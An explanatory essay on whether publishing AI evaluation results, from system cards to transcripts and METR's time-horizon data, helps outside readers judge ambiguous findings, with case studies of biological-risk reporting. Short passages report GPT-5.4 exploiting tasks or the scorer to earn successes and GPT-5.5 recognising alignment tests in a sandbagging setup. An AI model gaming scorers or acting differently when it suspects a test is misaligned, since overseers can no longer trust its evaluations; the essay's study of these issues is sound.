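# Whether publishing AI evaluation results helps outside readers interpret ambiguous results

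## What gets published and why results stay ambiguous

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to help people judge its capability or risk. One evaluation might ask the model a hundred biology questions, while another might test whether it can break into a poorly secured computer network. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run evaluations before they release a model, and so do government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a few independent organisations. Much of what they find becomes public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives the usual case for publishing, which is that it provides evidence for a developer's safety claim (its statement that a model's risk is acceptable) and lets other researchers examine the methods.

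Many of the results are still ambiguous. Informed readers can reasonably draw opposite conclusions about safety from the same number. When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a tool that kept crashing. Whether more disclosure helps outside readers (journalists, researchers, watchdog groups, regulators and anyone else the tester does not employ) depends on what they can see and what they can do with it.

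### Four levels of disclosure

The least a tester can publish is a verdict, such as "below our threshold for dangerous cyber capability", or a score, such as "83%". A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A reader who gets only the verdict has to trust the evidence and reasoning behind it without seeing them.

Most large developers also publish a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its test results, its safeguards and the developer's judgement of its safety. System cards vary a lot in how much detail they include. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed three developers' system cards and found, for example, that Anthropic described one set of hacking results for its model Claude Opus 4 only as "generally higher performance"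 than an older model's. The older model had already passed two of the three exercises.

The next level of detail below the card covers the tasks, prompts, scoring rule, tools and number of attempts behind a result. These details matter because the same model can get very different scores depending on them. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, which includes how much they spend. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which a tenfold larger budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at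 the largest budget. Readers who don't know the budget can't tell whether such a score is close to the most the model can do or far below it.

The fullest disclosure is the transcript, or log, which is the complete record of what a model wrote and did during one test run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into what the model received (instructions, tools), the loop of actions it then took, and the final answer with its grading. They argue for reading transcripts because a pass or fail score doesn't show why the model passed or failed. A model that fixes a software bug gets the same score whether it understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's history.

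Most public results come with little context. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the model-and-test combinations, at least one basic setting that a second tester would need to rerun the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported any result. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same pairing, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of those basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included none. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, so these figures don't specifically describe the risk tests in system cards. Even a reader who had all of those settings might still not know what the score means for safety.

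### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some results are ambiguous because the test has too few items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian innovation department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The score could easily have been different with another 100 similar questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model with 87 correct answers may therefore not be better. Real risk tests often have far fewer items. In the system card that Stein-Perlman examined, Claude Opus 4 solved one of three medium-difficulty network attacks. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that reproduces the Canadian range, gives a range of about 6% to 79% for one success in three.

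Running an evaluation more times would not settle a dispute over how to score it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Readers who care about honest task completion will prefer the lower figure, but those worried about what a resourceful model could achieve through such exploits might well find the higher one more informative.

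Results can also be ambiguous because a test may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might block its release, and watched for deliberate underperformance. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition. Its correct answers may therefore not show how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

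Finally, a developer may report a clear score without stating how it bears on the threshold. OpenAI argued in 2025 that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. Its Deep Research system scored 70% on them. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what score would count as sufficient. Readers therefore can't tell whether 70% is safely below the threshold, as it would be if the threshold were 90%, or already past it, as it would be if the threshold were 50%. More detail about the runs would not resolve this, because the missing information is part of the developer's reasoning.

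### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, helps clarify what disclosure can and cannot do for a reader. The numbers here are invented.

A reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous skill. The developer then publishes a score that is twice as likely if the model has the skill as if it doesn't. The reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, so the reader now thinks the chance is 33%.

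Next the developer releases the transcripts, which show whether most of the model's failures came from broken tools. This is a realistic possibility, since Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks. Finding broken tools would be evidence that the model has the skill, because a model with the skill needs some outside reason to fail and a model without it doesn't. Suppose the transcripts would point to broken tools with probability 0.7 if the model has the skill and 0.2 if it doesn't. If they do point to broken tools, the reader multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.7/0.2, which raises the probability to 64%. If they don't, the reader multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, and the probability drops to 16%.

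The estimate depends on the 0.7 and the 0.2, which aren't in the transcripts. They come from having watched many capable and many incapable models fail. A reader with no idea how to estimate them stays at 33%, however much the developer publishes. A reader who reverses them, and treats broken tools as a sign that the model was struggling with the task, will end up with a less accurate estimate than 33%.

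| Reader | If tools caused most failures | If they did not | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot weigh the transcripts | 33% | 33% | 0.22 |
| Has the right probabilities | 64% | 16% | 0.17 |
| Has them the wrong way round | 13% | 57% | 0.37 |

The last column shows the average squared gap between the reader's probability and the truth (1 if the model has the skill, 0 if not) over all the ways the example could turn out. It assumes that 33% was the correct probability before the transcripts came out. A lower number means more accurate judgements, and disclosure "helps" if it reduces this kind of error.

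Readers can become more confident without interpreting a result more accurately. The reader with the reversed probabilities moves from 33% to 13% on seeing the broken tools, becoming much more confident in the wrong conclusion. Readers can also agree because they have made the same mistake. Real disputes seldom have a known answer to score readers against, so experiments that give many readers the same evidence are useful.

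### Reasons for withholding

ISED advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default, but to withhold some material. Some details could enable misuse. A test of weapons knowledge may contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) would show others how to do the same. Other material must stay private to keep the test valid. Once a set of questions is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or by accident, in which case a high score shows little more than memorisation. ISED thinks evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large share of the questions.

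ISED advises evaluators to tailor what they disclose to three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and the developer, who may need full details of every vulnerability. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators should still explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add some synthetic examples.

Trade secrets aren't on the Canadian list, but they figure prominently in developers' own reasons. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list things a company may want to hide, including a model's architecture, its training methods and data, and the workings of its safeguards, where the commercial motive overlaps with a real security one. They also mention less defensible motives, such as protecting the company from copyright claims or obscuring which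 version of a model the evaluators tested. Outside testers often work under contract. According to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors must get written approval before publishing their work, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

Outside readers can't tell whether a company withheld information to protect the public or to protect itself. The withheld details are often the ones a reader would need to estimate figures like the 0.7 and the 0.2, such as the tasks, the failures, and the setup that produced them.

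### The case for disclosure and the case against relying on it

Kirgis and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at Princeton, UK AISI and Apollo Research, argue that disclosure makes scrutiny possible. They write that developers releasing models now ask the public "to trust benchmark results without evidence", and they want the release of logs to become the default, with controlled access where necessary. ISED makes a similar argument about test details. OpenAI also endorses much of this, subject to its right of approval. The best evidence for disclosure is that outsiders have caught errors. Stein-Perlman reports that Meta used some hacking tests to rule out dangerous capability, and that when other researchers redid the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right but its tests did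 not support it, which nobody could have established from the score alone.

The opposing view is that disclosure mostly adds material that outsiders cannot weigh. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm a16z argues in *AI Model Facts* that many proposed disclosure mandates bring "minimal benefit to end users" while burdening start-ups, and he would require only a short fact sheet. His firm invests in such start-ups, and the reader he has in mind is a customer choosing a product, who has little in common with a regulator or a specialist. Oddly, the fact sheet might include scores on standard benchmarks, the results most likely to reach a reader with no context.

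Other sceptics think the tests are too weak to be worth reporting. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, attacks "a flawed methodology", and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects to cherry-picked results. Both were talking about tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers. Their criticisms apply less well to tests that count solved tasks.

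People who want more disclosure make a more worrying version of the sceptical case. Reuel and colleagues write that missing context leaves interpretation "to those least well positioned to perform it", and the policy specialists they interviewed stressed how little time policymakers have for technical detail. Reuel and colleagues respond by building plain-language summaries. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to meaningful transparency, and several groups have since drafted standards. Kirgis and colleagues concede that a single transcript can run to a million tokens, so in practice another AI model does much of the reading, and humans then have to check its errors.

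These positions are closer than they look. Hardly anyone claims that an ordinary reader can interpret a raw transcript. Disclosure can still work as long as a few outsiders can supply the missing probabilities and everyone else can tell which outsiders to believe. The second condition may be harder to meet, since a regulator who can't assess the evidence may also struggle to tell which experts are reliable.

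Even the few readers able to scrutinise system cards will probably find it harder as models improve. There will be less time between a card's publication and any harm the model might do. Companies will keep more of their methods secret, so more of the argument in a card will rest on evidence that outsiders can't check. Companies will also have less reason to be frank if the risk rises and governments are ready to act on it, because a frank card could seriously harm the company that publishes it. On the other hand, AI tools can read far more transcripts than people can, and higher stakes should attract more critics. These are only forecasts, but critics already have more to attack when a developer publishes a sloppy card than when it publishes nothing. If the sloppy card gets worse press as a result, developers will learn to publish less.

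## Biological-risk results in system cards

Published risk results should be easiest for outside readers to interpret in biology, because there is more agreement about which capabilities are dangerous there than for many other risks, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Even so, a developer needs several steps to get from a test score to the claim that a model's risk is acceptable, and readers often see only some of those steps.

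### From a test score to a safety claim

Biological-risk assessments start by defining a threat. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold, CB-1, for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

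Developers can't safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, so they use proxies. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), one proxy is a set of 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. o3 answered 59% of them correctly. That score means little without something to compare it to, in this case the average human score of 40%.

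The score also has to reflect what the model can do, even on questions it would normally refuse. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, has found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other biology tests. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, since better elicitation might raise them.

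OpenAI's safety staff then use "indicators" to translate test results into possible risk levels, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and decides whether the model has reached the risk threshold. If it hasn't, the developer needs no further argument, because the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) that its confidence in its models' safety had so far come from their limitations, and that it would soon need reliable safeguards.

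To judge a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, outside readers need the results of the capability tests. If the developer relies on safeguards instead, the capability scores matter much less, and readers mostly need to know how hard the safeguards are to get past.

### OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports. The *Deep research system card* said that several biology evaluations showed OpenAI's models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI rated the system Medium, one level below High. In April it repeated the warning almost word for word for o3, and again decided that the model was below High.

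| Test | Deep research | o3 | Human comparators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 55–62% | 59% | 40% average |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (open-ended) | 27–28% | Below 42% in all versions but one, and always below 54% | 42% median expert, 54% expert consensus |
| Hands-on and unpublished know-how (multiple choice) | 68–72% | Between 63% and 80% | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% expert consensus |

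Readers can learn something about the models' knowledge from these scores. Both systems scored higher than the average person tested on multiple-choice virology questions, but mostly lower than the median of 19 PhD scientists on questions without answer options. However, outsiders could not work out how close either system was to High, because OpenAI did not publish its biology indicators or say which scores would have changed its conclusion.

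OpenAI also reported that outside experts who had seen deep research's evaluation results and used the model a little judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it. This is weaker than what OpenAI needed to show, because a model could meaningfully help novices without fully enabling them.

The critic who had objected to OpenAI's undefined phrase "sufficiently succeed" in hacking made a similar complaint about biology, arguing that OpenAI had published strong-looking results without explaining why they did not add up to a dangerous model. That seems right, but his claim that o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on all three tests in the table is too strong. On the protocol questions, only one version of o3 did at least as well as the median expert, and no version reached the expert consensus. On the know-how questions, o3 scored above one expert comparator and below the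 other. Readers can therefore use different rows of the table to support calling o3 either better or worse than experts.

The format of a test can also affect how readers interpret its results. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the test had become too easy to separate them. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct option instead of picking one. When it later tested both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Human experts average about 22% in the harder format, so o3's lead over them was also larger than it had appeared, though the two versions of the test have slightly different questions. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation because SecureBio published it after the system card came out. OpenAI did state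 which format it had used, but only a reader who knew the test well would have guessed that the format mattered.

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The next month, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it would treat that product as High and turn on the matching safeguards. It described this as a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI made the same choice for its main reasoning model in its *GPT-5* system card.

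*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interprets the ChatGPT agent rating to mean that OpenAI saw a risk of the model helping novices. This reading is fair and keeps OpenAI's hedge. But readers still could not check whether "on the cusp" was accurate, because OpenAI had raised the rating as a precaution and had never published a score that a model would need to cross.

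### Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic took the precautionary approach slightly earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model might have dangerous biological capabilities and applied stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections. Part of its evidence was a controlled trial of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a comparator. The trial measured how much the model helped people plan and acquire a biological weapon.

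An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, which avoids much of the guesswork of inferring a level of danger from a quiz score. But a plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory, and the result also depends on who took part, how long they had, what the control group could use and how the graders marked the plans. McCaslin and colleagues think Anthropic's trial could be very informative, but less so if third parties can't scrutinise how Anthropic ran it. The same critic thought the threshold was absurd and complained that Anthropic had mostly not explained what its thresholds meant or which tests it was basing the decision on.

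The card's private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" was even harder to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. One example question, with the dangerous parts redacted, would have made this much clearer.

These gaps matter less for Opus 4 than for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model covered by the same card. Anthropic was applying the safeguards to Opus 4 whether or not it was really dangerous, so readers had more reason to ask whether the safeguards worked than whether they were needed. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern and didn't need ASL-3 protections, so its claim that the model was safe rested on the tests. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be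 weaker than a possibly dangerous model and still be dangerous.

Anthropic applied the safeguards because it was uncertain and cautious, so readers also couldn't infer from its decision that Opus 4 was more dangerous than rival models whose developers had not done the same.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests with those of older Gemini models, but gave no human scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* adds human scores from published sources. Gemini beats human experts on three of the tests and may be level with them on the other three, although one of the human scores comes from a harder version of the test. This comparison looks much more worrying than one showing only that Gemini had improved somewhat on its predecessors. However, Google DeepMind said it considered the model safe because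 it did not consistently or completely get people through the key bottlenecks. That finding seems to come from open-ended testing, and the company did not publish the details. The human scores can therefore help outsiders interpret the six tests, but outsiders still can't assess the evidence that mattered most.

The developers' defence is that they rate risk by weighing all the evidence together, so no single score could settle the matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* accepts that this may be justified while the science is young. It asks developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, and leaves them free to change their minds later. This seems a modest request, and it would answer most of the critic's complaint.

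### STREAM and Audit Cards

McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard called STREAM, a checklist of 28 questions about how a developer reports a chemical or biological benchmark. The questions fall into six groups: the threat, how the test works and who grades it, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Each answer earns one point, half a point or nothing. The team sought feedback on the standard from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

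Under STREAM, a developer gets credit only for information in the model report itself, so a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper doesn't count. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that publicly vouches for them. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

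*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM retrospectively to the reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its three authors sent their draft ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria (for its protocol questions), Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so developers could improve a lot by adopting each other's reporting practices.

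*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a card that would list who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The card would also include reasons for the main choices, along with their assumptions and limitations. The paper scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these points, using a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25), badly on access and resources (0.35), and worst on selection and payment (0.15).

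The two proposals would expose different problems. STREAM would show that a score had no human baseline, while an audit card would show that the evaluators had two days and no access to a helpful-only model, or that the developer was paying them. Readers still couldn't determine from either one whether 59% is dangerous.

### STREAM applied to a 2026 card

In 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general release and has extra safeguards, while vetted users can apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it is near the CB-2 threshold but doesn't cross it. Informally applying STREAM's main criteria to the biology section gives a mixed result.

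| What STREAM asks for | What the biology section contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and capability | Definitions of both thresholds, and a table linking each test to a threat | Yes |
| Scores that rule danger in or out | Marks for "notable capability", but no score that settles either threshold | Partly |
| Example question and answer | None | No |
| Number of questions and scoring method | Clear for most tests, but no question count for the virology test | Partly |
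| Model version and safeguards during testing | An earlier helpful-only version for CB-1 tests, the final model for automated CB-2 tests | Yes |
| Elicitation | Time, computing and token limits for automated CB-2 tests, very little for CB-1 tests | Partly |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Eight attempts per model on CB-2 tests, single scores in the text for CB-1 tests | Partly |
| Human baseline | Expert average for virology, 57 specialists for one design task, none for some other tests | Partly |
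| Conclusion tied to evidence | Separate lists of evidence for and against CB-2 | Yes |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Not stated | No |

Several of the "partly" ratings arise because Anthropic describes its CB-1 tests only briefly, having covered them in earlier cards, and STREAM doesn't count those earlier descriptions. Someone who has read all the earlier cards loses little, but a journalist opening this one would have to find them.

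The biggest improvement on the 2025 reports is that Anthropic explains how it interpreted its results, so an outsider can disagree with particular steps. For example, Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable on the two long virology tasks. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic isn't reassured by the 0.77, because the model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points under the scoring guide. It doubts that any real ability was lost. This interpretation is plausible and goes against the company's commercial interest. It also shows that the thresholds for notable capability don't decide much by themselves.

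The evidence on CB-2 is harder to weigh. Anthropic's strongest single sign of danger came from a planning exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three generalists and three plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

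This result would be surprising if specialist knowledge still gave a large advantage, so it is some evidence for Anthropic's reading. But there were only three teams on each side, and generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance alone. Anthropic also doesn't describe any teams that worked without the model, so readers can't tell how much of an advantage, if any, the specialists would normally have had.

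Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends mostly on expert impressions. Reviewers rarely saw ideas they considered new. They also found that the model tended to go along with flawed plans even when it had identified the flaws, and gave over-optimistic estimates until someone pushed back. Anthropic adds that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on neat tests, and admits that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks but not expert probing or uplift trials, so a developer could score perfectly on it while saying little about the evidence that decided the case.

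Anthropic says it may analyse a capability threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards in place. For CB-1, the relevant evidence is therefore about the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the access controls and the protection against theft. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities through theft, though it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this. It describes the overall risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

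Few outsiders will read that far, because the card is 319 pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a detailed review by someone who regularly reads these documents, skips parts that have changed little since earlier cards. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer to make clear what has changed.

### Which claims outsiders can check

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahule rated 412 published claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale, according to whether they came with enough support for an outsider to check them. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

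These figures probably shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, and 24 reports from HELM, an academic benchmarking project. Many Hugging Face cards are a page or two long. A 319-page system card may well support more of its claims, but it could also contain many more that nobody outside the company can check. A low rating means that a claim's author didn't supply the evidence, not that the claim is false.

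*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the security centre of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. When Simula published the analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could run the models, because the company had suspended them after a US government order. Similar practices are common at the other companies, and Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than they do about how its models compare with competitors'.

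The biology tests have the same problem, often for good reasons. Outsiders can't rerun the two automated CB-2 tests because the company Dyno Therapeutics keeps the genetic sequences in them unpublished to prevent the memorisation that ISED warns about. The helpful-only model is even less suitable for release. Readers effectively have to trust someone's account of these results, which leaves the question of whether it should always be the developer's.

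Outside readers sometimes also have to trust Anthropic's account of its own mistakes. While preparing the new card, Anthropic discovered that tool errors had affected its earlier biology tests of Claude Opus 4.8, and it published corrected scores, which differed only very slightly from the originals. Outsiders could not have noticed the errors from reading the earlier card.

Simula also argues that Anthropic gave too little emphasis to some declines in safety, reporting them beneath a reassuring headline. This criticism concerns deception and resistance to attack more than biology, but it applies to any long card, because readers who have all the results can still take their overall impression from the summary.

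### A laboratory trial as an outside check

OpenAI and its critic disagreed about o3, but both treated written tests as a guide to what a novice could do with a model. Hong and colleagues tested novices' performance more directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with help from either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

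This is a reason to doubt that o3's virology score shows the model would make novices competent in a laboratory. Multiple-choice questions mainly test whether someone knows why an experiment failed, not whether they can carry one out.

However, the percentages represent only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is consistent with AI seriously hindering novices or nearly tripling their chance of finishing. Because so few people finished in either group, completion rates could also fail to reflect help that got novices further but not to the end. A large effect on completion now looks less likely for the 2025 models, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

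The trial therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong to add safeguards in 2025, since OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive evidence and Anthropic had claimed only that Opus 4 might be dangerous. Readers can also learn little from it about Mythos 5, which is about a year newer and which experts rated the strongest model they had evaluated. To interpret that model's scores with any confidence, readers would need a similar trial with 2026 models, in which enough participants finished the tasks to tell the groups apart.

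## METR's time-horizon data and its re-analysis by outsiders

METR publishes the results of individual runs and the code that calculates a time horizon from them, so anyone who doubts the analysis can redo it. Outsiders who wanted to check the biology results had little beyond the developers' own summaries.

Several people outside METR have re-analyzed its time-horizon data, partly because forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems might automate software work or AI research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

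### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The 66 shortest take people less than a minute. Another 157 come from the HCAST collection and take between about a minute and 30 hours. The other five are long AI research tasks from the RE-Bench collection.

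METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled contractors to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Long tasks are the most likely to need an estimate, and METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

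An AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the relationship between the model's success rate and the logarithm of the task's length:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that has many similar ones in the suite.

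Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve that fits both results has a *β* of 1 and a horizon, *h*, of two hours. If the 20% came from ten attempts, four passes instead of two would more than double the horizon, to about 4.3 hours.

METR also reports a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by randomly resampling the groups of similar tasks, the tasks and the attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the suite. METR treats the human times as exact, so the interval doesn't account for error in them.

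*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in two hours. It also compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since an experienced employee would usually be faster.

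### What METR releases and what it keeps private

METR's public repository covers both versions of the suite. It contains results for individual runs, the length of each task, a label showing whether that length came from human attempts or an estimate, and the analysis code.

According to METR, the instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. METR withholds the rest to prevent memorisation. The repository also gives only the average human time for each task, not the individual times.

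Outsiders can therefore redo nearly all the statistics, but they mostly can't judge whether a task was fair or see how much the contractors' times varied.

### Too few tasks in the range that mattered

Late in 2025 an outside researcher counted the tasks in the original suite and found only 14 that took people between one and four hours, the range that included the horizons of the best 2025 models. The researcher argued against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from 14 tasks. Because descriptions of the tasks were public, a developer could also raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

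Another reader's check contradicted part of this criticism. The researcher suspected that success fell steadily with task length only because the data included tasks that take a few seconds. The other reader reran the analysis without those tasks and found almost the same slope, though the results were more scattered. The researcher admitted to having judged the pattern by eye.

METR staff accepted the main complaint. One of the original paper's lead authors wrote in METR's notes on the method's limitations that a set of about 170 tasks had been large enough at first but its size was "now becoming a problem". He added that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's published interval for that model was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

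When METR moved to the larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, so METR had stated its uncertainty fairly. But quoting GPT-5's horizon to the nearest minute had implied more precision than the estimate supported.

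*You're gonna need a bigger boat* makes the related complaint that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. But both models were tested on the same tasks, so a suite with harder tasks would have lowered both estimates. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as METR points out.

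### Growth curves that fit equally well

The most ambitious re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, borrowed a method from educational testing. METR's curve treats all two-hour tasks as equally hard. The re-analysis instead gives each task its own difficulty, as the testing method does for exam questions, and models how AI ability changes over time.

Four growth curves fitted the data about equally well: one with steady exponential growth, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. Their forecasts differed widely. Some forecasters associate a horizon of 125 years of human work with fully automated coding. Models would reach that horizon in about July 2032 with steady growth, and in December 2029 on one of the accelerating curves. On the curve that levels off, they almost never reached it.

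A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of these curves. The outside author added the older models and still found little difference in fit. Korenblit then tried a trend with a bend. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, but Korenblit found that the bent and straight trends also fitted "almost equally well".

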